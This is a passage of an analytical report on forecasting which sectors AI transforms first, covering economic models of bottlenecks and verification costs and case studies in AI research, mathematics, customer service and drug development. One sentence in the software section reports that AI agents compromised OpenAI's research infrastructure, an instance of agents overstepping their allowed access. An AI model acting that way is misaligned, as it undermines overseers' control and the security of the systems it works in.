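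The formula gives the duration of one project, not the number of projects a sector can complete. If reasoning is cheap, a company might run 100 projects at once, provided it can find enough laboratories or building sites.

### Intelligence saturation

Economists have a model for how much a sector can produce when one input is plentiful and another is scarce. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply it to AI by dividing the economy into an intelligence sector, which contains everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which contains everything that needs a body, a machine or somebody's presence. Surgery and classroom teaching therefore belong to the physical sector, although both take a lot of thought.

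In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu explain the idea with the example of a baseball batter. A better brain would help him hit more balls, but some would still be out of his reach. They use the term "intelligence saturation" to mean that each addition of intelligence helps less than the one before.

In their model, the output $Y$ depends on the physical output $P$ and the intelligence output $I$:

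$$Y=\left[\tau P^{\rho}+(1-\tau)I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\tau$ is the weight of the physical sector, and $\rho$ describes how easily one kind of output can replace the other. Economists usually convert $\rho$ into the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma=1/(1-\rho)$. The two kinds of output are complements (like planes and pilots) if $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes (like a bank's branches and its app) if it is above 1.

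With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, $\tau$ is ½ and $\rho$ is −1, so the equation becomes

$$Y=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{2P}+\dfrac{1}{2I}}.$$

If $P$ and $I$ both start at 1, output is 1. Increasing intelligence tenfold while the physical side stays the same raises output to 1.82. As $I$ grows further, the term $1/(2I)$ shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited intelligence can at most double output. For any negative $\rho$, the ceiling is $\tau^{1/\rho}P$.

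The same calculation with other elasticities gives very different results:

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | No ceiling |

Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, taken from estimates of how easily American manufacturers replace labour with capital, because nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence outputs. This is a serious weakness because a different value below 1 could change the conclusion. At 0.9, the two sectors would still be complements, but the ceiling would be 512, which would hardly limit anything. The model also covers the whole economy, while the elasticity surely differs between sectors. For example, a video call can replace some visits to a doctor, but a bus passenger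 still has to be physically moved.

The two sectors also develop at very different speeds. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, so it falls fivefold in about 14 months. The average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall that much, from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. Building is also slow, with manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million taking an average of 25.6 months.

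Kording and Marinescu's evidence that intelligence has already begun to saturate is less convincing. They point out that information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, and that Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. But the Danish result predates the reasoning gain of 2026, and the savings would also have been small if companies hadn't yet learned to use the tools. They also cite research in which the highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than those just below them, but a comparison among people is poor evidence about machines that may go far beyond the human range.

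The ceiling also rises with $P$. A reader of Kording and Marinescu's article objected that AI could design robots, and factories to make them, which would quickly increase what the physical sector can do. They accept that better robots could make physical labour much easier to replace, but they expect progress to be slow. Economists disagree about such limits in general. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts papers by Charles Jones, in which a few hard-to-improve tasks hold back growth, with a 2026 model in which growth can still explode if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

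### Who checks the work

In some sectors the scarce input will be people who can tell whether the AI got it right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will become the main limit on growth. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the verification cost, which is what it costs to check that an AI system's work is right. Their formula for the verification cost is

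$$c_H=w\cdot\frac{t}{S},$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $t$ is the time before an error becomes apparent, and $S$ is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, but a bad investment in a new company can take years to fail. The expert doesn't spend those years checking, of course. Catalini and colleagues count them because someone is responsible for the undetected error all that time. The formula is therefore better for ranking tasks than for calculating a price.

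Catalini and colleagues use this to explain which AI products spread first. Chat, images and short pieces of code were all things that a person could check in seconds. They sort work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people verify it | Runaway risk zone: companies are tempted to use the work unchecked |
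| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone: people do the work, and others can judge it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work, and even experts struggle to judge it |

Checking a model's work can use up the time it saves. Suppose an employee needs an hour to write a report and a model drafts one almost instantly. Checking the draft takes 10 minutes, and the employee has to rewrite one draft in ten from scratch, so the average saving is $60-10-6=44$ minutes. If another model's drafts take 45 minutes to check and one in four is useless, the average saving is $60-45-15=0$, even though that model might score well on a benchmark.

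Expensive checking doesn't always slow adoption, though. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies into using AI work that nobody has verified, so errors would build up unseen. A forecaster therefore has to know whether anyone, such as a regulator or an insurer, can make companies check the work. If someone does, expensive checking delays adoption; otherwise the sector may change quickly, and companies may find out later that some of the work was wrong.

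A new way to check AI's work can open a sector to AI as effectively as a better model can. If people can turn a judgement into a test that a computer runs, such as whether a program produces the right output, checking takes almost no human effort. Asking a second AI to check is less reliable, because both may miss the same errors. Human checkers could also become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing it. Catalini and colleagues warn that companies that automate junior jobs will have fewer experts later.

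### Work that may not be worth automating

People may keep doing a task that AI can do and that is easy to check, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes this argument about a world that already has AGI. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines they control, but that each task uses a certain amount of computing power.

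He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too, or its value rises without limit. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, advancing science, and logistics and delivery. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and design, could stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, but people may keep doing some of the supplementary work permanently.

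The reason is opportunity cost. Suppose a hotel receptionist earns $25 an hour, and the computing power needed to replace her could do energy research worth $60 an hour. Using it at the reception desk would waste $35 an hour, so she keeps her job. But her wage can't rise above $60, because the hotel would then save money by paying for the computing power instead.

*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a prediction that most jobs will survive. Restrepo is more cautious. He shows only that some supplementary work may remain, and says this could possibly be much of today's work. Being supplementary doesn't protect work from automation if it takes little computing power. Customer support is one of his examples, and a chatbot can answer many routine questions with very little computing power.

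The model describes the very long run and has no dates, so a forecaster can't use it to predict which sector will change by 2030. If it is right about logistics, though, warehouses and delivery vans would eventually be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to the chapter, questions the model's assumption about physical work. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is.

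Comparing costs is useful today, even without AGI. A robot may handle boxes as well as a warehouse picker, but the warehouse has no reason to buy it if each box costs more to move. That cost has to include the model, the machine, its repairs and the people who supervise it.

### Could AI remove its own obstacles?

Some forecasters think a sufficiently capable AI would work on the obstacles too, rather than having to wait for the other inputs, as we have assumed so far. In the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks.

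Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, applies this to office work in *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on much like a new employee. Buteau, in *Situational Awareness is the AI acceleration thesis in one place*, explains that, unlike a chatbot, such a worker would learn how the company operates, use its existing tools, notice its own mistakes and ask for help when it needed it. The company would not have to rebuild its procedures around the AI, and the need to rebuild procedures is much of why new technology spreads slowly.

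Davidson (2023) argues in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that if AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them within a few years, many companies would get little from the early models and then a great deal from the first ones that could do a whole job. Automating a fifth of someone's job is awkward because the tasks depend on one another. Companies have usually needed decades to reorganise for partial automation, and they wouldn't have that long. Davidson also suggests that superhuman systems might find honest ways to overcome regulatory barriers, for example by persuading officials that wider use would cure diseases.

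He offers this only as a counterargument to his own view. Assuming AI does what people want, he weakly expects about three years between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about ten years for its use to grow from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks. He expects use to grow more slowly because of the usual delays in adopting technology, resistance from workers and organisations whose jobs are at risk, and caution about handing decisions to machines.

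In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a more radical version, an "industrial explosion" in the physical sector itself. It has three phases. First AI directs human workers, then robots and factories build more robots and factories, and finally machines manufacture things atom by atom. They consider whether the physical economy could eventually double every week, and where natural resources would limit its growth. In the saturation model, intelligence would then increase $P$ as well as $I$, and the ceiling would keep rising.

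The first phase matters most for forecasts of the next few years because it doesn't need any new machines. An AI that helps an inexperienced electrician do an expert's work increases physical output straight away. The later phases need robots, and the forecaster is still trying to predict when those will arrive.

Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for work done at a screen and weaker where progress has to wait for evidence. A regulator who wants to know whether a treatment is still safe after two years has to wait two years, however persuasive the applicant is. But slow adoption so far doesn't refute him, because the models that fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard are not yet the drop-in workers he describes.

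### Evidence that would favour each side

The time formula can help test whether AI is removing a sector's obstacles. If reasoning took 30% of a process's time before the advance, faster reasoning alone can make the process at most 1.43 times faster. A sector that goes well beyond its limit must have shortened or skipped some of its slow steps. If no new law, extra money or unrelated invention explains this, it is evidence that AI is removing obstacles. A sector that speeds up a little and then stays near its limit while the models keep improving would support Amodei's view of the short run, and Kording and Marinescu's.

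Spending provides another test. In the saturation model, when the two outputs are complements, the plentiful one becomes so cheap that its share of income falls. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and 100 times as much intelligence, the intelligence sector's share drops from 50% to about 1%. With an elasticity of 2, it rises to 91%. So if a sector's spending shifts towards machines, buildings and people on site as AI improves, the physical side is probably the limit. Lichtenberg reports that construction workers on data-centre projects earn about 32% more than those on other projects. This fits the pattern, although a rush to build data centres would raise their pay under either theory.

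The delay between a model's release and its routine use is also informative. If a model met the employee standard and companies began using it within months of its release, without reorganising first, that would support Aschenbrenner's view. It would cast serious doubt on his view if most companies still hadn't found a use for such a model after it had been on sale for several years.

### A checklist for finding the limiting factor

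1. Choose one unit of what the sector delivers, such as a treated patient, a completed trip or a packed order, and list every step it goes through. Record how long each step lasts, including the waiting.

2. Find out what causes each wait. Count it as reasoning only if more or faster thinking would end it. Then calculate $s$ and the limit, $1/(1-s)$.

3. Imagine that unlimited expert reasoning becomes free tomorrow, and work out what the sector would run out of first. Be specific: "hardware" is too vague, while "scanners in rural hospitals" is something a forecaster can count.

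4. Look up how fast the supply of that input has grown and how its price has changed. If it grows by 3% a year, the sector will probably not grow much faster until someone finds a way round it.

5. Look for a way round it. Could the sector need fewer of the slow steps, or would customers accept something digital instead? An example that already works somewhere is worth more than a plausible idea.

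6. Find out who checks the result, how long an error can stay hidden, and whether a company is free to skip the check.

7. Compare the full cost, including machines and supervision, with what the sector pays now.

8. Suppose the limiting factor is gone, and go through the list again. If the next obstacle is almost as restrictive, removing the first one will change very little.

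## Testing the method on software, mathematics and customer service

Better models have already had time to affect software, mathematics and customer service, so a forecaster can test the method on them before applying it to hospitals, cars and robots. The three test sectors also belong in any forecast of which sector changes first. Someone who ranks healthcare, self-driving vehicles and robotics in the right order has still missed the most important change if software was transformed years before all of them.

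On exposure alone, programmers and call-centre agents should come near the top, because they do nearly all their work at a screen or on the phone. Research mathematics should come later, because creating new knowledge is the top level of Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's scale of cognitive complexity. Under the checklist for limiting factors, however, the scarce input in all three fields will probably be people who can check the work, since none of them has to wait for clinical trials, scanners or vehicles.

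### Software and AI research

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Both figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer on recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors), reports that Greg Brockman gave a similar share for OpenAI in April.

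Lines of code are a poor outcome measure, since a model can write thousands of them without improving anything. The same explainer gives a better example from April 2026, when Anthropic released more than 800 fixes to its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, and errors fell 1,000-fold. Engineers estimated that people working without AI would have needed four years.

The labs make these tools themselves, so they are hardly typical software companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, makes 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the site where most programmers share their work. In a separate study of how people use the agent, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with any coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Coding agents are therefore a routine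 paid service well outside the labs, although agents may write far less than 80% of the code at other companies.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how many of the research tasks that staff give the company's agents get done without anyone stepping in. The figures here are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

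| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depends heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and this alone could raise the average success rate. If half the tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, the average is 52%. If staff learn what agents are good at and shift to 80% monitoring, the average rises to 68% with the same model. Such a shift may explain some of the doubling since March.

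Agents still need a good deal of human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

#### Does more code mean faster progress?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the main result is that Anthropic's models are improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

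So engineers ship eight times as much code, and the models improve about twice as fast. This is what the time formula would lead us to expect. Suppose that writing code used to take a share $s$ of the time needed to improve a model, that it became eight times faster, and that everything else stayed the same. Then

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/8}=1.9,$$

which gives $s\approx0.54$. METR's interval corresponds to values of $s$ from about 0.38 to 0.73. These are plausible numbers, but this is only a rough consistency check. Eight times as many lines surely doesn't mean eight times as much useful programming, and agents help with other steps too.

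The method also predicts that another step will become the limit. The Next Web reports that this has happened at Anthropic, where human code review is now the limit. In its September report, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and it names computing power as another limit.

One weakness of METR's estimate is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so the new limits may be looser than the formula suggests.

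The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, which is well short of automating the field. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) gives "No" as the early answer from a new Epoch AI test.

Software doesn't need a regulator's approval for each new version, but companies sometimes impose similar restrictions on themselves after an accident. When OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was about to deploy.

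#### Finding flaws in software

AI's apparent effect on the search for security flaws depends heavily on the measure used. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares several public records. AI is credited with most of the increase in flaws disclosed in 2026 for cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of free software, but with only a small part of the increase for Firefox and Microsoft. Severe flaws have generally increased less than minor ones, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly than the total.

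A forecaster would report a huge change by counting the software flaws disclosed, but a modest one by counting the flaws exploited. Both counts would be accurate, but the number exploited is closer to what a bank or a hospital cares about.

### Mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

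We can compare this with an older baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia and estimated that a notable one has a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them are still open after a century. At that rate, the number of solutions to expect from 100 open problems in half a year is

$$100\times(1-2^{-0.5/100})\approx0.35.$$

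The actual number was about 90 times as high, which is the clearest trend break in any of these fields. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own list, but no reasonable correction would remove a gap that large.

The change is smaller for less famous problems. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, and the share resolved has risen from 35.5% to 47.2%.

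#### How a computer checks a proof

A mathematician normally writes a proof in ordinary language and leaves out steps that other specialists can fill in. Referees then have to fill them in, which can take months, and they sometimes miss a mistake. A machine-checked proof works differently:

1. Someone, or a model, writes the statement of the theorem in a formal language such as Lean, in which every symbol has one exact meaning.
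2. The proof follows in the same language, with no gaps. Each step has to follow from the axioms or from earlier results by a fixed rule.
3. A small program, the kernel, goes through the steps one at a time. If a single step doesn't follow, it rejects the proof.
4. A person compares the formal statement with the original problem, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is worthless.

Only the last step needs an expert, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had 17 million lines, too many for any referee to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of results, certified the proof the next day.

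Catalini and colleagues' formula for verification cost includes the time before an error becomes apparent. For software, that time falls from months or years to the time the program takes to run.

An unreliable model can also be useful when its answers are easy to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company had given its model, a success rate of roughly 9%. In most jobs, an assistant that failed this often would create more work than it saved. In mathematics, the failures waste only computing time if a program can reject them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. For an earlier set of ten problems, OpenAI gave a total of about $2,000, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves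 Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and errors got through in the rest. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others the day after the release, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Lean would not accept a proof with an error like that. But even the formal proofs needed checking. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. When hundreds of results arrive at once, even a brief expert check of each one creates a backlog.

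#### Results without uses, so far

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them, some practical. The results count as invention with very little diffusion, in the terms used for sectors.

Mathematics could therefore rank first or nearly last, depending on the outcome measure. It has changed more than any other field when measured by problems solved, but people outside mathematics have seen almost no benefit so far.

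### Customer service

Call centres look easy to automate because the work is conversation and companies need no permit to use a chatbot. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak.

This decline is a trend break because it followed ten years of growth, but it is small, averaging a little under 2% a year over nearly three years. It started long before GPT-6 Astra, so the reasoning gain of 2026 can't have caused it, though it may yet speed it up.

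Revelio says the fall began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Companies have been moving this work to cheaper countries for decades, which could explain the fall in rich countries but not a fall in the world total, since a job that moves from Ohio to Manila is still counted. AI is the obvious possible cause, but better websites and apps also reduce the number of people who call.

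The call-centre industry is still growing in the Philippines, one of its main locations. Contact-centre and business-process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, 2026). The figure includes firms that do other office work, so it overstates the growth in call centres alone.

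Wages may explain part of the difference. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot costs $0.50 per enquiry, passes 30% of enquiries to a person, and makes mistakes that cost the company another $0.60 on average.

| | Agent alone | Chatbot, with an agent for 30% of enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Agent costs $5.00 per enquiry | $5.00 | $0.50 + $1.50 + $0.60 = $2.60 |
| Agent costs $1.50 per enquiry | $1.50 | $0.50 + $0.45 + $0.60 = $1.55 |

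The chatbot nearly halves the cost with the expensive agent but saves nothing with the cheap one. If the chatbot improves enough to pass on only 10% of enquiries and its mistakes cost $0.20, the cost with the cheap agent drops to $0.85, and that agent's job is at risk too. Growth in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what will happen in 2028.

Employment is also an incomplete measure. If chatbots now deal with many enquiries that nobody used to answer, the service may have changed far more than the number of jobs. A good forecast would predict how many enquiries are resolved without staff and how many of those customers have to get in touch again.

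### Adoption by industry

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in producing goods or services. In August 2025, 9.7% said yes, up from 3.7% in the autumn of 2023. In the information sector, which includes software publishers, telecoms companies and news organisations, the share was about one in four, roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants.

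The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people ask Claude to do. Its January 2026 edition analysed conversations from November 2025 and found that about a third involved computer and mathematical tasks (Anthropic, 2026). Programmers are especially fond of Claude, so this share probably exaggerates software's lead over other fields.

Both sources support the broad order that exposure predicts, with digital work ahead of physical work. They are much less useful for ranking individual sectors. The survey counts a firm as a user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. It has no separate line for customer service, because call-centre agents work for banks, shops, airlines and outsourcing companies. The index sorts conversations by task, so those of a programmer at a hospital count towards software. Both sets of figures predate the reasoning gain of 2026, so they can be used to test the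 order of adoption but not to show how that gain changed it.

### What explains the order

| Field | Digital output | Cheap checking | No permit needed | Change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes, for formal proofs | Yes | Well-known problems solved at about 90 times the old rate |
| Software and AI research | Yes | Partly, since tests are cheap and review is not | Mostly | Anthropic's models improve about 1.9 times as fast |
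| Customer service | Mostly | Partly, since some mistakes surface only when a customer complains | Mostly | Employment 5.3% below its peak |

How easily work can be checked best explains the different results in the three fields, because the other two features, digital output and not needing permits, are nearly the same in all of them. Digital output does help explain why information companies are so far ahead of restaurants. It seems to determine which fields can change early, while ease of checking determines how fast they change. We can only tell whether permits matter as much by looking at sectors that need them.

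The labs' own choices support the same conclusion. Training a model by trial and reward is much easier when a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, as it can for proofs and much code. Easy checking may therefore have helped mathematics and software in two ways, by making the models better at them and by making the results easier to trust.

This comparison is tentative because the last column mixes solved problems, the speed of progress and jobs. A common measure might narrow the gaps or even reverse the order of software and customer service. We also have only three cases, and we already knew the results when we picked the features. Ease of checking explains less within software, where OpenAI's agents fail at serving code three times out of four even though a computer can test it.

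The method did well at finding the next obstacle, such as code review at Anthropic, and at predicting that an eightfold gain in one step would give a much smaller gain overall. Exposure got the broad order right but made customer service look almost as ready for change as software, because it ignores what an agent's work costs now. The method did worst on mathematics. The cognitive scale placed original research furthest out of reach, but models solved famous problems while still failing to meet Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office work.

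A task that is hard for people will therefore not necessarily change late. Forecasters can learn more by asking how quickly and easily someone would discover the AI's mistakes.

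## Healthcare: discovering and testing drugs

Drug development is a good test of the common claim because its early steps involve a lot of thinking, much of it at a screen, while its later steps involve long waits for trial results. A drug company may need six years of trials to find out that it picked the wrong molecule, whereas a computer can check a mathematical proof within a day.

### From a target to an approved drug

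A drug project usually starts with a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and little else, and the company chooses the best one as its candidate. The candidate must then pass animal tests, three phases of human trials and a regulator's review.

The industry's average time for finding a candidate comes from *AI Meets IPF*, an article from the drug company Insilico Medicine. The figures from phase 1 onwards come from BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, which counted drug programmes between 2011 and 2020.

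| Step | What the company wants to know | Typical time | Share that pass | Where reasoning acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and candidate | Which molecule might work? | 2.5–4 years | – | Choosing the target, designing molecules, deciding what to test |
| Animal tests | Is it safe enough to try in people? | Often a year or more | – | Predicting harmful effects |
| Phase 1 | Is it safe in a small group, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | 52% | Planning the trial and analysing the data |
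| Phase 2 | Does it do anything for patients? | 3.6 years | 29% | Choosing the right patients and dose |
| Phase 3 | Does the benefit hold up in a large trial? | 3.3 years | 58% | Planning the trial and analysing the data |
| Review | Will the regulator approve it? | 1.3 years | 91% | Writing and reading the application |

Multiplying the four pass rates shows that about 8% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. More drugs fail in Phase 2 than in any other stage. A molecule can be safe, reach its target and act on it as intended, but still fail because the target matters less to the disease than researchers expected.

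### If discovery took a tenth of the time

The median time for clinical development was 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and sells data about them. If finding a candidate takes 3.25 years, the middle of the range above, then the two stages together take 13.25 years. Making discovery ten times faster gives

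$$0.325+10=10.325\text{ years},$$

so the drug arrives about 2.9 years sooner. Using the ends of the range instead gives a saving of 2.3 to 3.6 years. The animal tests don't affect the saving, because they add the same time to both totals.

Making discovery ten times faster would save three years, which can mean a great deal to somebody with a fatal disease, but the whole process would be only 1.3 times faster. Instant discovery would save four more months. Cutting clinical development by a third would save 3.3 years, slightly more than the tenfold gain in discovery.

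Clinical development hasn't become shorter so far. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that it took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. These figures don't measure the effect of AI drug discovery, since a typical drug that finished trials in 2025 had entered them around 2015. They do suggest that the software now used to run trials has not yet made the process faster overall.

### A century of biology in ten years

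Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". This is a far bolder claim than a gain of three years. In *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), the period starts only after powerful AI exists, so no one can yet show that the forecast is wrong.

Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speedup, while the calculation above allows only a 1.3-fold one. Both could be right, because the calculation is for a single drug and the forecast is for a whole field. Millions of AI researchers could run thousands of projects at the same time, even if each project took as long as before.

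But trials would still limit which drugs reach patients within Amodei's ten years. A drug that entered its first trial on the day powerful AI arrived, and took the current median time, would reach the market just as the ten years ended. Drugs that the AI discovered later would miss the deadline. So if the forecast covers treatments people can get, and not just knowledge, trials will also have to become much shorter.

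McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply that the science publisher Asimov Press published, raises a problem that comes well before the trials. He doubts that biologists could use a superintelligence to its full potential today, because they lack the high-quality data it would need. He considers many of the obstacles physical, not computational, and gives examples from ordinary laboratory work:

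- Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day.
- Biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. They have to try it. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe of all, yet hundreds of its genes have no known function.
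- The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but it has stopped falling since 2020.
- A London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects.

McCarty shares Amodei's hopes and agrees about many of the obstacles, but they differ mostly on what has to come first. Amodei relies on very capable AI to overcome the obstacles, while McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before they can build the AI models that would transform the field. He admits that this is partly circular, because those improvements may themselves require better AI.

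The gasket case could support both arguments. Better reasoning might have suggested contamination in the first week. But if the written records didn't mention the residue, a person or robot would still have had to look at the dish to notice it. McCarty's argument is stronger when the data doesn't exist than when it exists but nobody has looked through it properly.

#### An enzyme system that nobody can use yet

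AI agents are best at searching existing data, and they can do it quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That is about 20,000 hours of agent work, or as many hours as one person works in ten years at a full-time job.

The novelty of the finding is disputed. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations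 and that its biology team had no access to them.

If Mestre is right about the guidance, the 21-hour figure understates the work, because it leaves out the time people spent working out where the agents should look. The dispute matters less for a forecast about healthcare, because in early October nobody yet knew what the system does. CRISPR took about 25 years to go from discovery to use. AI may shorten that interval too, but the experiments that show what an enzyme is good for will take much longer than the search, which took less than a day.

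### Rentosertib

The best evidence about AI-discovered drugs comes from rentosertib, an Insilico Medicine drug that has reached the last phase of trials. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. AI found the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and designed the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper on the drug's discovery, reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from target to candidate. Phase 1 then tested the drug in 78 healthy volunteers.

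Insilico then ran a phase 2a trial, a small first test in patients, in China. The company assigned 71 people at random to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting what. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives the results by group:

| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
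|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Any adverse event | 70.6% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The trial was mainly about safety, but the result that made the news was a change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

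This is encouraging because the disease normally makes breathing steadily worse, but the evidence is weak. The two groups differed by about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% range of about −11 to 248 ml, so chance could just about explain the difference. The dose with this benefit also had the highest number of serious adverse events, seven among 18 patients. Quality-of-life measures were largely inconclusive, although coughing improved at the highest dose. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes plans for a second phase 2a trial of 60 adults in the United States.

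The next test is much larger. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reported that 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Together with the earlier dates, the company's plan gives a complete timetable for one AI-discovered drug:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies the target |
| About mid-2021 | It nominates the candidate |
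| April 2023 to August 2024 | Phase 2a |
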